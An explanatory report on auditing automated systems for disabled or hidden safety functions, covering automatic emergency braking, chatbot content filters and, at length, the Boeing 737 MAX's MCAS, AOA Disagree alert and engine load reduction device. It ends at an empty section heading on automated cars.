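# Auditing deployed AI systems for disabled or hidden safety functions

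## What safety functions are and how they come to be missing

Automated systems often contain what engineers call safety functions, parts whose only job is to prevent or limit harm. Cars brake on their own when a driver does not react, airliners warn pilots who fly too low, and companies that run chatbots put filters around them to block dangerous requests. A safety function can be absent, switched off or broken for years while the rest of the system runs normally, and the people who depend on it may not know. In an audit for disabled or hidden safety functions, the organisation that runs the system or someone from outside checks for this. Most of the methods come from aviation, road vehicles and industrial machinery, and applying them to AI models is newer.

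The term "safety function" comes from formal standards. *Functional safety and IEC 61508* (2004), a guide to the main international standard for protective systems, applies it to any function that a system must perform to keep risk at an accepted level. A sister standard for electric motor drives, which Schneider Electric reproduces in a product manual, adds that the function must achieve or maintain a safe state "in respect of a specific hazardous event". This addition is useful to an auditor because a function can protect against one event and not another. For example, a car's braking system may stop it for other cars but not for pedestrians.

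### From input to indicator

*What is Functional Safety?*, an introduction from the industry body The 61508 Association, describes a typical system as having a sensor that measures something, a processor that compares the measurement with a preset limit, and an actuator that corrects the situation or carries out an emergency action. An audit also has to examine the indicator that shows people when the function has acted or cannot act.

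Automatic emergency braking has all of these. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), issued a standard for it in 2024 and answered carmakers' objections later that year in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). Sensors such as cameras and radar detect what is ahead, and software calculates whether a collision is imminent. If it is, the car sounds and shows a warning, and if the driver still does not brake, the car applies the brakes itself. The standard requires this to work at any forward speed between 10 and 145 km/h for a vehicle ahead, and between 10 and 73 km/h for a pedestrian. A separate warning light, the telltale, comes on when the system detects a malfunction that takes it below the required performance.

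A chatbot's content filter follows the same sequence in software. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes the filter around the OpenAI models that Microsoft hosts for other companies. The input is the user's prompt, and then the model's answer. Classifiers, which are separate models that sort text, rate both as safe, low, medium or high for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The service blocks anything rated medium or above unless the customer has chosen another threshold, as Microsoft's *Configure content filters* explains. The indicator is an error code in place of an answer, or a note in the response that the filter removed or cut short the text. A filter of this kind, outside the model, is called a guardrail. The model may also refuse a request because of its training, which is a different safety function that users can easily confuse with a guardrail.

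A design has single-sensor dependence when one wrong reading is enough to make the whole chain act dangerously or fail to act. The usual remedy is redundancy. *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance to aircraft makers, defines redundancy as more than one independent way of doing the same job. It counts a set of failures as a single failure if the maker cannot show that they are independent of each other. Two cameras behind the same windscreen, for example, are not independent, because mud on the windscreen can block both. An event that defeats several supposedly independent parts at once is called a common-cause failure.

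### The ways a function can be missing

The cases below differ in who knows that a safety function is missing and what traces its absence leaves, so an audit that looks for only one of them will miss the others.

- Nobody installed it. Twenty carmakers had put automatic braking on at least 95% of their US vehicles by the end of 2023, according to a Reuters report in Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, which leaves up to one vehicle in twenty without it.
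- It is off by default. In Google's *Safety settings*, the adjustable filters for Gemini 2.5 and later models stay off until a developer turns them on, although built-in protections against core harms, such as content that endangers children, always remain.
- The maker, the operator or the user switched it off. Uber, which both developed and ran its self-driving test cars, disabled the factory-fitted automatic braking on them whenever its own software was driving.
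- Something inhibits it in certain conditions. NHTSA lets a car's braking function drop out when the driver selects tow mode or low-range four-wheel drive.
- It broke and nobody noticed. When Microsoft's filter is down, the request still goes through, unfiltered, with the ordinary code for success; on most Boeing 737 MAX aircraft the AOA Disagree alert, a warning that two sensors conflict, did not work.
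- Other logic overrides it. A customer of Microsoft can attach a different filter configuration to a single request, and that configuration replaces the one set for the deployment as a whole.
- It is there, but its users do not know. Boeing did not describe MCAS, software that could push the 737 MAX's nose down, in the pilots' manuals.

The last case overlaps with hidden control logic, a category broader than safety functions. Hidden control logic consists of rules a system acts on that nobody has disclosed to its users, operators or regulators. It matters here because people cannot check or compensate for a function they don't know about.

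In what follows, a "disabled" function is one that exists but cannot act, whether because of a choice, a setting or a fault. An "inhibited" function is one that somebody deliberately disabled for certain places, times or conditions but left running otherwise. A "bypass" is an authorised disabling that is meant to be temporary.

Reading the manual does not settle which case applies. For example, the main text of Microsoft's configuration page lists "prompt shields", classifiers that look for attempts to manipulate the model, among the filters that are on by default. But a table further down the page lists the shield against indirect attacks as off. In these attacks, the malicious instructions are inside a document that the model reads. A developer who read only the main text would believe the deployment had a protection that it may not have.

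### Why nobody notices

A demand is a situation in which a safety function should act, and for most safety functions demands are rare. A fire extinguisher in an aircraft engine does nothing on thousands of flights, so the crew cannot tell from an uneventful flight whether it would have worked. The fire detector beside it runs all the time, but it also gives no signal until there is a fire.

A missing safety function can go unnoticed for years. Suppose, for illustration, that a driver needs automatic braking once in ten years on average, and that these demands arrive at random. The chance of a year without one is then e^(−0.1), or about 90%, and the chance of five years without one is about 61%. If the braking had failed completely, about 61% of drivers would therefore have no occasion to discover it in five years. An operator with 10,000 such cars would have about a thousand demands a year,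 so the failure should be visible in the fleet's records long before any one driver could notice it, provided that someone checks them.

The FAA calls a failure latent if nobody detects it and no warning signals it when it occurs. Exposure time is the interval between one time an item is known to work and the next. A function that nobody ever checks has an exposure time as long as the life of the system. Warning lights shorten exposure time for some faults but do little about deliberate settings, because a filter that a developer has switched off is not malfunctioning. When the Gemini filter is off, the service blocks nothing automatically and returns no metadata, according to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*. An operator who searches the logs for blocked requests will find none, just as if the filter had been on with nothing to block.

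On a busy chatbot service, a safety function may be needed every hour, but its absence can go unnoticed because people who wanted a harmful answer and got one have little reason to complain.

### Nuisance alarms and the case for switching off

People usually disable a safety function because it acts when it should not. A nuisance alarm is an alarm or intervention when there is no danger. Some are unavoidable, because sensor data is never perfect and the designer has to set the threshold somewhere. At 100 km/h, a car that brakes at 0.9 g, the figure carmakers used in one of their own calculations for NHTSA, needs about 44 metres to stop. To avoid a stationary obstacle, the software must start braking at least that far away, when the driver may still be about to steer around it. Braking that early will sometimes be unnecessary, but delaying until a collision is certain would mean hitting some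 obstacles.

Rarity makes the trade-off worse. Take a million traffic situations, of which ten really call for emergency braking. A system that catches 99% of real dangers and brakes wrongly in one safe situation in 10,000 will brake correctly about ten times and wrongly about a hundred times. That sounds like an accurate detector, and ten out of eleven of its interventions are still nuisances. Suppose the maker raises the threshold, so that wrong braking falls to one in 100,000 and detection to 80%. Now there are about ten nuisances, eight correct interventions and two dangers that the system misses. (The numbers are invented; the pattern holds for any detector of rare events.)

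Content filters involve the same choice, which Google leaves to the developer. The "block few" setting blocks only content with a high probability of being unsafe, while "block most" blocks content with a low probability or higher. Google warns that its ratings measure probability, not severity, so "The robot punched me" may score higher than "The robot slashed me up", though many people would think the second is worse. Loosening the threshold can therefore let through serious harms as well as minor ones if the classifier is unsure about them.

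Nuisance alarms can lead people to turn a safety function off. The FAA had inhibited the low-altitude warning on Guam's radar because of them before an airliner hit a hill there in 1997, according to the FAA's *Korean Airlines Flight 801, HL7468*. Truck drivers have told US regulators that automatic brakes reacted to the shadow of an overpass or to guardrails on a curve, the trucking magazine Land Line reports in *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected* (2026). An NHTSA investigation of certain Freightliner trucks, open since May 2023, began with 18 complaints, and some of those trucks came to a complete stop in a traffic lane. Eighteen complaints don't show how often such stops happen, but a driver who has been through one may turn the system off anyway.

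Regulators and carmakers disagree about whether drivers should be able to turn automatic braking off. NHTSA's standard bans any control whose sole purpose is to do so, with an exception for law enforcement. Carmakers asked for a switch, and Volkswagen supplied data from more than 30,000 cars in Europe, where drivers may have one. Across 12 million trips, only 0.2% of the cars had the braking switched off more than ten times, and the carmakers estimated that fewer than 0.005% of trips were affected. That estimate may be too low. If 60 cars, or 0.2% of 30,000, had ten deactivations each, the total would be 600, which is 0.005% of 12 million, so the estimate appears to leave out drivers who used the switch ten times or fewer. NHTSA rejected the argument for a different reason, that European roads and driving habits differ from American ones. The carmakers also feared that requiring zero contact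 in track tests would greatly increase false braking, but NHTSA said they lacked evidence. The agency has since proposed delaying the standard from 2029 to 2031 because the technology had "not progressed as much as expected".

There are good reasons to disable a safety function, and an auditor who treats every disabled function as misconduct will soon lose the operator's cooperation. Two systems that control the same brakes can issue contradictory commands, so NHTSA allows automatic braking to switch itself off when another vehicle system would interfere with it. Toyota pointed out to the agency that a car with a misaligned sensor may be safer with the function off than with false braking. A mechanic also needs to bypass automatic braking when running a car on rollers with a wall in front of the radar. Similarly, a tester needs to turn off an AI model's guardrail to see how the model behaves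 without it. Microsoft offers approved customers an "annotate only" mode, in which the classifiers rate the text but block nothing. An operator can use this mode to count how many harmless requests a filter would have stopped.

These cases differ from neglect mainly in whether somebody authorised the change, whether anything else covers the hazard in the meantime, and when the function comes back. NHTSA expects automatic braking to turn back on each time the driver restarts the car, except in some four-wheel-drive modes with mechanical controls that the electronics cannot reset. A setting in a chatbot's configuration, by contrast, stays as it is until somebody changes it.

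### Is it there, is it on, does it work?

An auditor has to find out whether each safety function is present, switched on, and working. NHTSA's standard for automatic braking addresses all three questions. Carmakers must install automatic braking that operates at speeds up to 145 km/h. A warning light must come on when the system detects that it has fallen below the standard. In track tests at speeds up to 100 km/h, the car must stop without touching a dummy vehicle or pedestrian.

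These provisions leave gaps. NHTSA has no performance test for the equipment requirement, so above 100 km/h a car must have a function that no official track test exercises. The agency also does not require the car to detect every possible malfunction. It usually checks a malfunction warning lamp by creating an obvious fault, such as disconnecting the power, and seeing whether the lamp lights. FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* reports that the agency's proposal to delay the standard would also add procedures to verify malfunction detection. Having the function also does not guarantee that it works. NHTSA cites tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, in which cars approached a stationary vehicle at 70 km/h. Of the 2023 models tested, 10% avoided the vehicle in every run, compared with 56% of the 2024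 models.

Each question needs different evidence. Design documents and parts lists help show whether the function is there. To check whether it is on, an auditor compares the running software and settings with the baseline (the approved record of what they should be) or asks for an attestation (signed evidence, usually from the hardware, of which software is running). To check whether it works, the auditor runs a trigger test, which creates a harmless demand and watches for the response. A successful trigger test answers all three questions, but only for that kind of demand at that moment. If nothing happens, the auditor still does not know whether the function is missing, off or broken.

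A model's safe behavior can also mislead an auditor, because a model can refuse harmful requests even when its filters are off. Google leaves its adjustable filters off, saying the model is safe enough without them. A polite refusal from such a model is evidence about its training, not about the filter. An error code with a safety label suggests that the filter acted.

### Operators, outside auditors and their access

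The operator is the organisation that runs the system, such as an airline, a robotaxi company or a bank with a chatbot on its website. It is often not the maker, and may know less about the system than one would expect. A company that rents a model through Microsoft can read its own filter settings but cannot examine the classifiers behind them. An outside auditor works for neither the operator nor the maker, and may be a regulator, a hired specialist or an uninvited researcher.

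An auditor with outside access can only send inputs and see outputs. One with inside access can also examine code, settings, logs, model weights or staff records. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) use finer categories in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Their black-box access is outside access, white-box access covers the model's inner workings, and outside-the-box access covers documentation, code, deployment details and the developer's own test results. Despite its name, outside-the-box access is a form of inside access as the term is used here. It is probably more useful than white-box access for finding a switched-off filter, because the relevant setting is in the deployment and not in the model's weights. Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors should disclose what access they had, because a clean result means little without that information.

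*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) presents black-box access as the minimum that any auditor should have. It argues that such access yields concrete evidence about the specific system and that the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. For safety functions, that guarantee holds only if the auditor's requests run under the same settings as everyone else's. Microsoft's per-request override shows how easily the settings could differ. An operator could apply a strict filter to the auditor's account and a lax one to the public's, and an auditor with outside access to only that one account could not tell.

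## The Boeing 737 MAX: one sensor, undisclosed control logic and an alert that did not work

An auditor with inside access can still miss hidden control logic. The FAA worked with Boeing for almost five years before certifying the 737 MAX in March 2017, but the agency's engineers still did not clearly understand MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), software that could push the aircraft's nose down without any command from the pilots. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. In both accidents, a wrong reading from one sensor activated MCAS.

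Much of the public evidence is in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and in places it reads like a prosecution. But the staff had an estimated 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others, and they quote Boeing's internal emails.

### What MCAS was for and how it acted

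Boeing wanted a more fuel-efficient 737 without designing a new aircraft, so it put larger engines on the existing one. The wing sat too low for them, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. This changed how the aircraft behaved at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Adding thrust at a high angle pitched the nose up even more, and if the angle grows too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. In a tight high-speed turn that the FAA requires as a test, pilots also felt the control column slacken as they pulled, although the rules call for a smooth force. Boeing first considered small metal vanes on the wings, but they did not solve the problem, so it chose software.

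MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots normally raise and lower the nose with the elevator, a hinged surface at the back of the stabiliser. They also tilt the stabiliser itself, which is called trimming, to take the load off the control column. The stabiliser is much larger than the elevator, so when it is far enough out of position, a pilot can pull the column all the way back and still be unable to raise the nose.

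As Boeing first delivered it, MCAS worked like this:

1. A flight control computer read the angle of attack from one sensor. The aircraft had two, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time.
2. If the reading was too high while the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS tilted the stabiliser nose-down by a fixed increment.
3. The pilot could tilt it back with an electric trim switch on the control column.
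4. When the pilot released the switch, MCAS reset. If the reading was still too high five seconds later, MCAS added another increment, wherever the stabiliser already was.

This sequence normally ends when the nose drops and the measured angle falls, but it repeats indefinitely if the sensor is stuck at a high value. According to Boeing's message to airlines after the Lion Air crash, a single command could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. If, for example, a pilot trimmed back 1.5 degrees after each movement of that size, the stabiliser would be 5 degrees further nose-down after five rounds. The FAA (2020), in its review of the aircraft before letting it fly again, concluded that after several such commands a crew could not hold the nose up with the elevator alone.

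Boeing relied on pilots to counter a false activation of MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, explains the reasoning. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so it would move it only about 1.1 degrees in the four seconds a pilot was assumed to need to recognise the problem and respond. A pilot could easily overcome that much movement. But a full increment of 2.5 degrees took about nine seconds, so the four-second assumption covered less than half of it.

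The four-second figure came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming. The panel found no study that supported it and cited a NASA experiment in which working airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot needed more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". The House Committee found that Boeing never gave this result to the FAA, its customers or 737 MAX pilots.

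The safety assessment also contained a questionable calculation. Boeing rated a certain MCAS failure as hazardous, which limits its probability to one in ten million. To meet that limit, Boeing multiplied the probability of the failure by one in a thousand, for the chance that the aircraft would be in a rarely used part of its range of speeds and manoeuvres. The failure itself could then have a probability as high as one in 10,000. The Joint Authorities Technical Review said that this approach was not standard and that the one-in-a-thousand figure came from guidance for choosing test flights. Both aircraft were lost while climbing after routine take-offs, which suggests that the calculation relied on a protection that did not exist.

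### The two flights

The sensor that set off MCAS on Lion Air 610 was a refurbished part. Xtra Aerospace, a repair shop in Florida, approved it for service in November 2017 with an error of 21 degrees. Lion Air's mechanics fitted it to the left side of the aircraft in Denpasar on 28 October 2018. Indonesian investigators verified that the maintenance manual's installation test could reveal such an error, but they could not determine that anyone had performed the test properly.

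The aircraft flew to Jakarta that night with the bad sensor. The left stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, ran for the whole flight. Warnings showed that the left and right speed and altitude readings disagreed, and MCAS kept pushing the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser's motor. They did so with the cutout switches and landed safely. The captain then reported a problem in the maintenance log but didn't mention the stick shaker or the cutout switches, which were probably the two facts most useful to the engineers. The next crew took off in the morning and crashed 13 minutes later.

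So a repair shop's calibration and an installation test had both missed the fault, and no one had traced it to the sensor even after it nearly overwhelmed a crew in flight. Each of these was a chance to discover a latent failure, and the flight placed an actual demand on the crew's emergency procedure.

After the crash, Boeing sent pilots a bulletin on 6 November and the FAA issued an emergency order the next day. Both described what to do if the stabiliser moved without a command, but neither mentioned MCAS. Boeing did not explain MCAS to all the airlines flying the aircraft until 10 November.

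The Ethiopian crew therefore had a procedure to follow. According to the Ethiopian investigators' interim report of March 2020, the left sensor's reading jumped to about 75 degrees soon after take-off, while the right sensor's stayed near 15. The pilots cut power to the stabiliser motor, as the procedure required, but could not trim the aircraft by hand. They then apparently restored power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

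Investigators still disagree about why the sensor failed and how much the pilots contributed. In its final report of December 2022, the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau attributed the crash to MCAS's repeated commands and traced the bad reading to an electrical fault. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which had taken part in the investigation, agreed about MCAS but published its objections to much of the rest. It argued that a foreign object, most likely a bird, had broken off the sensor's vane. It also wanted the probable cause to include the crew's inadequate use of the electric trim and failure to manage thrust, and it faulted the airline for not preparing its pilots. France's investigators also thought the Ethiopian report contained too little about the crew.

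The NTSB's argument about the crew is partly persuasive, since the engines stayed near take-off power and the aircraft flew so fast that the trim wheel became very hard to turn. But the crew was also dealing with a stick shaker, conflicting instruments and software that many pilots had first heard of four months earlier. An electrical fault in the sensor and a bird strike would require different repairs, but MCAS would have acted on the wrong reading in either case.

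### How the logic stayed hidden

MCAS was only partly hidden, because Boeing told regulators and customers about it. But Boeing made the system look minor, kept information about it from pilots, and changed it after many of the descriptions were written. In a letter to the House Committee in September 2020, Boeing said its employees had repeatedly disclosed the system by name to the FAA, foreign regulators and customers, and had called it new. The committee's staff accept that Boeing provided such information. For example, Boeing gave Southwest Airlines a 75-page presentation in July 2014 that described MCAS on two slides.

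The motive was partly cost. Boeing had promised that pilots of the previous 737 could move to the MAX with no more than "Level B" training, which is done on a computer rather than in a flight simulator. At a meeting in May 2013, employees worried that emphasising MCAS as a new function might increase certification work and pilot training. Someone complained in Boeing's compliance database that "every new buzzword" meant new manuals and costs. The older 737 already had a function called Speed Trim, which moves the stabiliser automatically as airspeed changes, and MCAS was technically part of it. The group therefore decided to keep using the name "MCAS" inside the company but describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim. A Boeing employee whom the FAA had authorised to do certification work on its behalf agreed to the plan.

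Boeing had also considered a cockpit light to show when MCAS had failed, and a design memo from November 2012 includes a mock-up. Boeing dropped the idea because the existing Speed Trim warning would cover the failure. Notes from a May 2014 meeting show that the issue was still under discussion. The notes list an MCAS failure as minor if the crew got a warning and major if they did not, and describe the Speed Trim system as "not all that reliable". A separate light would have made pilots aware that MCAS existed, but it would not have lit when a bad sensor made MCAS act, because the computer would not have detected a failure.

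Boeing originally designed MCAS for high-speed turns, and a late change made it dangerous. During test flights, Boeing found that the aircraft also handled unacceptably when approaching a stall at low speed, so it extended MCAS to those conditions. The stabiliser has to move further at low speed to have the same effect, so the new version had more authority over the aircraft. Senior managers approved the redesign on 30 March 2016. A few hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to take MCAS out of the pilots' manual, arguing that it operated "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope", and the FAA agreed.

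The House Committee found no evidence on whether the technical pilot had been informed of the redesign, so those few hours do not establish a cover-up. Two senior managers said they believed he should have been informed, but neither was certain that he was. If he did not know, he honestly described to the FAA a system that no longer existed. This possibility is more troubling for an auditor than a cover-up, because the error could have been exposed by comparing the description with the current software but not by questioning people about their honesty.

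The Joint Authorities Technical Review found the same kind of gap throughout the certification. Boeing did not consistently update its safety assessment as MCAS changed, and nobody evaluated how the changes might affect the crew's workload. The panel wrote that the FAA was "not completely unaware" of MCAS, but information about it arrived in fragments and went to groups that were not in contact with one another. The FAA board that decides on pilot training did not fully know about MCAS, partly because it was missing from the draft manual. MCAS used the stabiliser to change how the control column felt, which the regulations had never provided for. The panel thought the FAA would probably have demanded a special study of this if it had had all the information, and that the study would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator.

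After the Lion Air crash, the FAA examined its own files on MCAS. The draft review, which the Department of Transportation's inspector general later summarised, concluded that an independent reviewer could not have understood the full system from Boeing's safety assessment. The FAA had plenty of documents, but no single up-to-date account that covered the system from the sensor to the movement of the tail, including every condition in between.

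Pilots had even less information about MCAS. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told Congress in 2019 that the company wanted manuals to contain what pilots needed to fly the aircraft, without extra detail about systems. That aim is reasonable, since a manual nobody can absorb is also unsafe. But the Indonesian investigators pointed out that a crew that had never heard of MCAS might mistake its movements for ordinary Speed Trim, which moves the stabiliser more slowly. In January 2019, Boeing was still telling the FAA that it had valid reasons for leaving MCAS out of the training material.

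### The alert that depended on an option

The AOA Disagree alert, a separate safety function, could have shown pilots that a sensor was wrong. This message should appear on the main flight display when the two angle-of-attack (AOA) readings differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. Boeing made the alert standard on the 737 in 2006. The AOA indicator, a dial showing the angle itself, was optional, and fewer than 20% of the MAX aircraft delivered before the Lion Air crash had it.

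The alert's software came from a supplier, now called Collins Aerospace, which worked to Boeing's requirements. In January 2014, a joint review produced a requirement that tied the alert to the optional indicator, so an aircraft without the indicator would have no alert either. In June, Collins noticed that the written requirements were unclear on whether the alert depended on the indicator and asked Boeing to clarify. Boeing answered in November that it should not, and the versions Collins delivered between January and April 2015 followed that instruction.

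The fix for a different fault then made the alert depend on the indicator again. The display also has a "fail flag", which appears when there is no valid reading from one of the sensors. In May 2015 Boeing reported that the alert could appear at the same time as the flag, even though an invalid reading cannot meaningfully disagree with anything. Collins fixed this in July by making the software check that the indicator was on display before it showed the alert. This stopped the two messages from appearing together, but on aircraft without the indicator the check always failed, so the alert could never appear.

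Boeing tested the change, confirmed that the fail-flag problem was gone, and closed the report on 29 July 2015. Testing whether the alert triggered on a display without the optional dial, with the two sensor inputs set more than 10 degrees apart, would have exposed the new fault. Software engineers call a repair that breaks something that used to work a regression. The usual safeguard is to repeat the old tests after every change, in every configuration that customers can buy.

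Boeing discovered the fault in August 2017, three months after airlines had begun flying the MAX. After an internal review, it decided that the missing alert did not make the aircraft unsafe and that the repair could wait for a software update due in 2020. The employee acting for the FAA agreed again. In October, one employee wrote that pilots needed a bulletin "to let them know what they may be missing". A colleague preferred a less urgent kind of notice, which Boeing drafted but never sent. In August 2018, Boeing issued Lion Air a manual that still described the alert as working.

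At the time of the Lion Air crash, about 200 of the roughly 250 aircraft delivered, or about 80%, were flying without a working alert. The House Committee writes in its timeline that Boeing had "knowingly" delivered all of these. This is slightly overstated, because the first of them left the factory before Boeing learned of the fault in August 2017. Neither Lion Air nor Ethiopian Airlines had bought the indicator, so neither aircraft that crashed could show the alert.

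Boeing and the Indonesian investigators disagreed about how much the missing alert mattered. Boeing called the alert supplementary information that did not direct the crew to do anything. Its safety review board decided in December 2018 that the missing alert was not a safety issue, and an FAA board agreed in February 2019. The Indonesian investigators concluded that its absence significantly reduced crews' awareness of their situation. The replacement sensor on the Lion Air aircraft was wrong by 21 degrees, more than twice the alert's threshold, so a working alert should have shown the crew flying from Denpasar to Jakarta the sensor disagreement that was causing the other warnings. The alert might have helped most after that flight landed, by giving Lion Air's engineers a reason to test the sensor that night, though nobody can know whether they would have.

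In July 2019, the FAA's acting administrator, Dan Elwell, told the House Committee that FAA rules had not required Boeing to provide the alert, but that once it was part of the approved design, it had to be present and working on every aircraft built to that design. Under this principle, an auditor only needs to show that a function is in the baseline and does not work, not that it is critical. However, as of September 2020, the committee knew of no penalty over the alert.

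The repair took just over three months, not three years. Boeing sent Collins new requirements on 14 November 2018, and the FAA certified the corrected software on 25 February 2019. In October 2019, Muilenburg told Congress that Boeing had made a mistake, and the chief engineer of its airliner division said he was not sure why the company had not told customers.

### The redesign

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019 and let it return in November 2020, after its staff had spent more than 60,000 hours on the review. Boeing's first proposals dealt with when MCAS activated and reset. As testing continued, the FAA broadened its demands to the whole system that moves the stabiliser. It required that, after any foreseeable failure of that system, safe flight must not depend on how fast the crew carries out a procedure. That requirement made the four-second assumption unnecessary and the argument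 over the pilots somewhat less heated.

MCAS now compares both sensors and does not act on a false reading from one of them. When the angle of attack becomes too high, it can act only once until the angle comes back down. It can also move the stabiliser only as far as the pilot can still control the nose with the elevator. Any one of these changes would have made the accidents less likely, and each covers a case that the others do not. For example, if both sensors froze at the same wrong angle, the comparison would find nothing wrong, but the limits on how often and how far MCAS can move the stabiliser would still protect the crew.

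The drawback of comparing two sensors is that pilots can lose MCAS, which Boeing added to improve the aircraft's handling. When the sensors disagree, the software cannot determine which is right, so the safe response is to switch MCAS off. The pilots need to know about the disagreement, which makes the AOA Disagree alert more important than before. Boeing corrected the alert so that it works on every MAX, with or without the optional dial.

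The review also found that a very unlikely fault in a flight control computer, which had played no part in either crash, could move the stabiliser and require the pilots to react quickly. Boeing added a monitor across the aircraft's two flight control computers that detects and shuts down wrong stabiliser commands from either. The FAA also had the sensors' repair manual changed to include a final independent check for the kind of error that went undetected at Xtra's workshop. Before each grounded aircraft could carry passengers again, its operator had to use a special fixture to move each sensor's vane to known positions and check the readings.

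### An earlier case: Turkish Airlines 1951

The previous generation of the 737 also had a control system that relied on a single sensor. On 25 February 2009 Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a 737-800, crashed short of the runway at Amsterdam, killing nine of the 135 people on board. The Dutch Safety Board published its investigation report in 2010. The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground using reflected radio waves. At about 1,950 feet the left one began to show −8 feet. The autothrottle, which controls engine power automatically, used the left altimeter's reading. A reading of −8 feet normally means the aircraft is on the runway, so the autothrottle cut the thrust to idle, as it would in the last moments of a landing.

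The autopilot was using the right-hand altimeter, which was working. While the autothrottle held the engines at idle, the autopilot raised the nose further as the speed fell, to keep the aircraft on the normal approach path. The crew were descending onto that path from above, when idle thrust is normal, so at first nothing looked wrong. They noticed the loss of speed only when the stick shaker went off at about 460 feet, and they could not recover in time.

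This case closely resembles MCAS. The autothrottle did not use a second, working sensor on board, and a false reading triggered an action that would have been correct if the reading had been true. Pilots' manuals did not explain that the autothrottle relied on the left altimeter even when the right-hand autopilot was flying. Boeing had looked into earlier reports of this fault and decided that crews would notice it and cope.

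There are differences as well. The Turkish crew could see the falling speed and a display showing that the autothrottle had gone into its landing mode, and the Dutch investigators criticised them for continuing an approach they should have abandoned. They could also override the throttles by hand. MCAS left its crews less time and came back after they had corrected it. Still, an auditor who had read the Dutch report when Boeing was designing MCAS would have had good reason to ask which other automatic functions on the 737 acted on the word of one sensor. (How to trace such a dependence, and how much a second sensor reduces the risk, comes later.)

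### The load reduction device

A more recent dispute concerns a safety function on the MAX that worked. The aircraft's LEAP-1B engines, made by CFM International, contain a load reduction device. *Potential Risk Management Issue after Engine Load Reduction Device Activation* (2025), a bulletin from the European aviation regulator EASA, describes it as a mechanical part that gives way at a set load when the engine's fan is badly out of balance, usually because a bird has broken some of the blades. The damaged fan then spins freely and no longer shakes the engine and wing. The crew cannot control this process.

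On two Southwest Airlines flights in 2023, the device had the side effect of letting smoke into the aircraft. Birds struck an engine after take-off from Havana in March and from New Orleans in December, and each time the device released the fan. Oil then leaked into the hot engine and burned. Because these aircraft take their cabin air from the engines, smoke filled the cabin on the first flight and the cockpit on the second, where one pilot had trouble seeing past the first officer, a few feet away. Both crews landed safely.

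Crews did not know about the device, which Boeing had put in the maintenance manual but left out of the pilots' manual, according to a Seattle Times article in AviationPros' *After 2 Serious 737 Max Engine Incidents at Southwest, Boeing Alerts Pilots* (2024). Boeing explained that the device does not affect handling, that the crew cannot influence it, and that no procedure changes when it activates. This may all be true, but pilots still needed to know which checklist to use with a failed engine and smoke on board. Three might seem to apply, but only the one for a fire or severe damage, in which the pilot shuts down the engine and pulls its fire handle, stops the smoke at once. Boeing told airlines this in a February 2024 bulletin and later added the device to the pilots' manual.

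A Southwest pilot compared the omission to MCAS in a confidential complaint to the FAA. The designs are not comparable, since the device cannot move the flight controls and there is no sign that it is defective. But the comparison holds for disclosure, because in both cases Boeing decided what pilots should know based on what the function was supposed to do, and gave too little weight to what else might happen when it activated.

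In June 2025 the NTSB's *Mitigations Concerning Load Reduction Device Activation in CFM International LEAP-1B Engines* made five recommendations. The only urgent one was for the FAA to ensure that airlines tell their pilots what had happened and what to do. The others were for Boeing and CFM to finish a software change that limits the smoke, for regulators to make it compulsory, and for several authorities to check related engines on Airbus and Chinese aircraft. Aviation Week's *NTSB Urges Swift Action, More Awareness On CFM Leap Safety System* reported that the board had talked to several 737 pilots and found that some might not be fully aware of the two incidents, more than a year after Boeing's bulletin. This suggests that revising a manual can achieve little by itself, though a few conversations cannot show how common the problem was. The FAA told FlightGlobal that it agreed with the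 recommendations, had already alerted operators, and would require the permanent fix.

FAA staff had disagreed about what to do in the meantime. According to AVweb's *Pilots In Dark About Safety System Behind Cabin Smoke Incidents*, the agency's accident investigators criticised Boeing for not telling pilots about the device and wanted crews to shut off the air from at least one engine during take-off. Another group, which had the final say, declined to order this because it feared that the extra step would add to pilots' workload and create new risks.

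The Department of Transportation's inspector general examined that decision in *FAA Followed Its Policy When Responding to Fume Events in Boeing 737* (2026). The audit found that the FAA had followed its procedures, but that the deciding group had not addressed all of the investigators' concerns. According to AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue*, one pilots' association told the auditors that some pilots might still not know about the device's effects. US airlines were flying 612 of the affected MAX aircraft in May 2025. The inspector general expected the software change to be ready in 2026 and installed on the whole fleet by mid-2028, and had heard of no further activations as of January 2026. The auditors also found that flight simulators did not adequately reproduce the device or the smoke, so a pilot could learn the right checklist but never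 have practised it while unable to see the instruments.

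## Automated cars: disabled braking and cameras that fail to notice poor visibility

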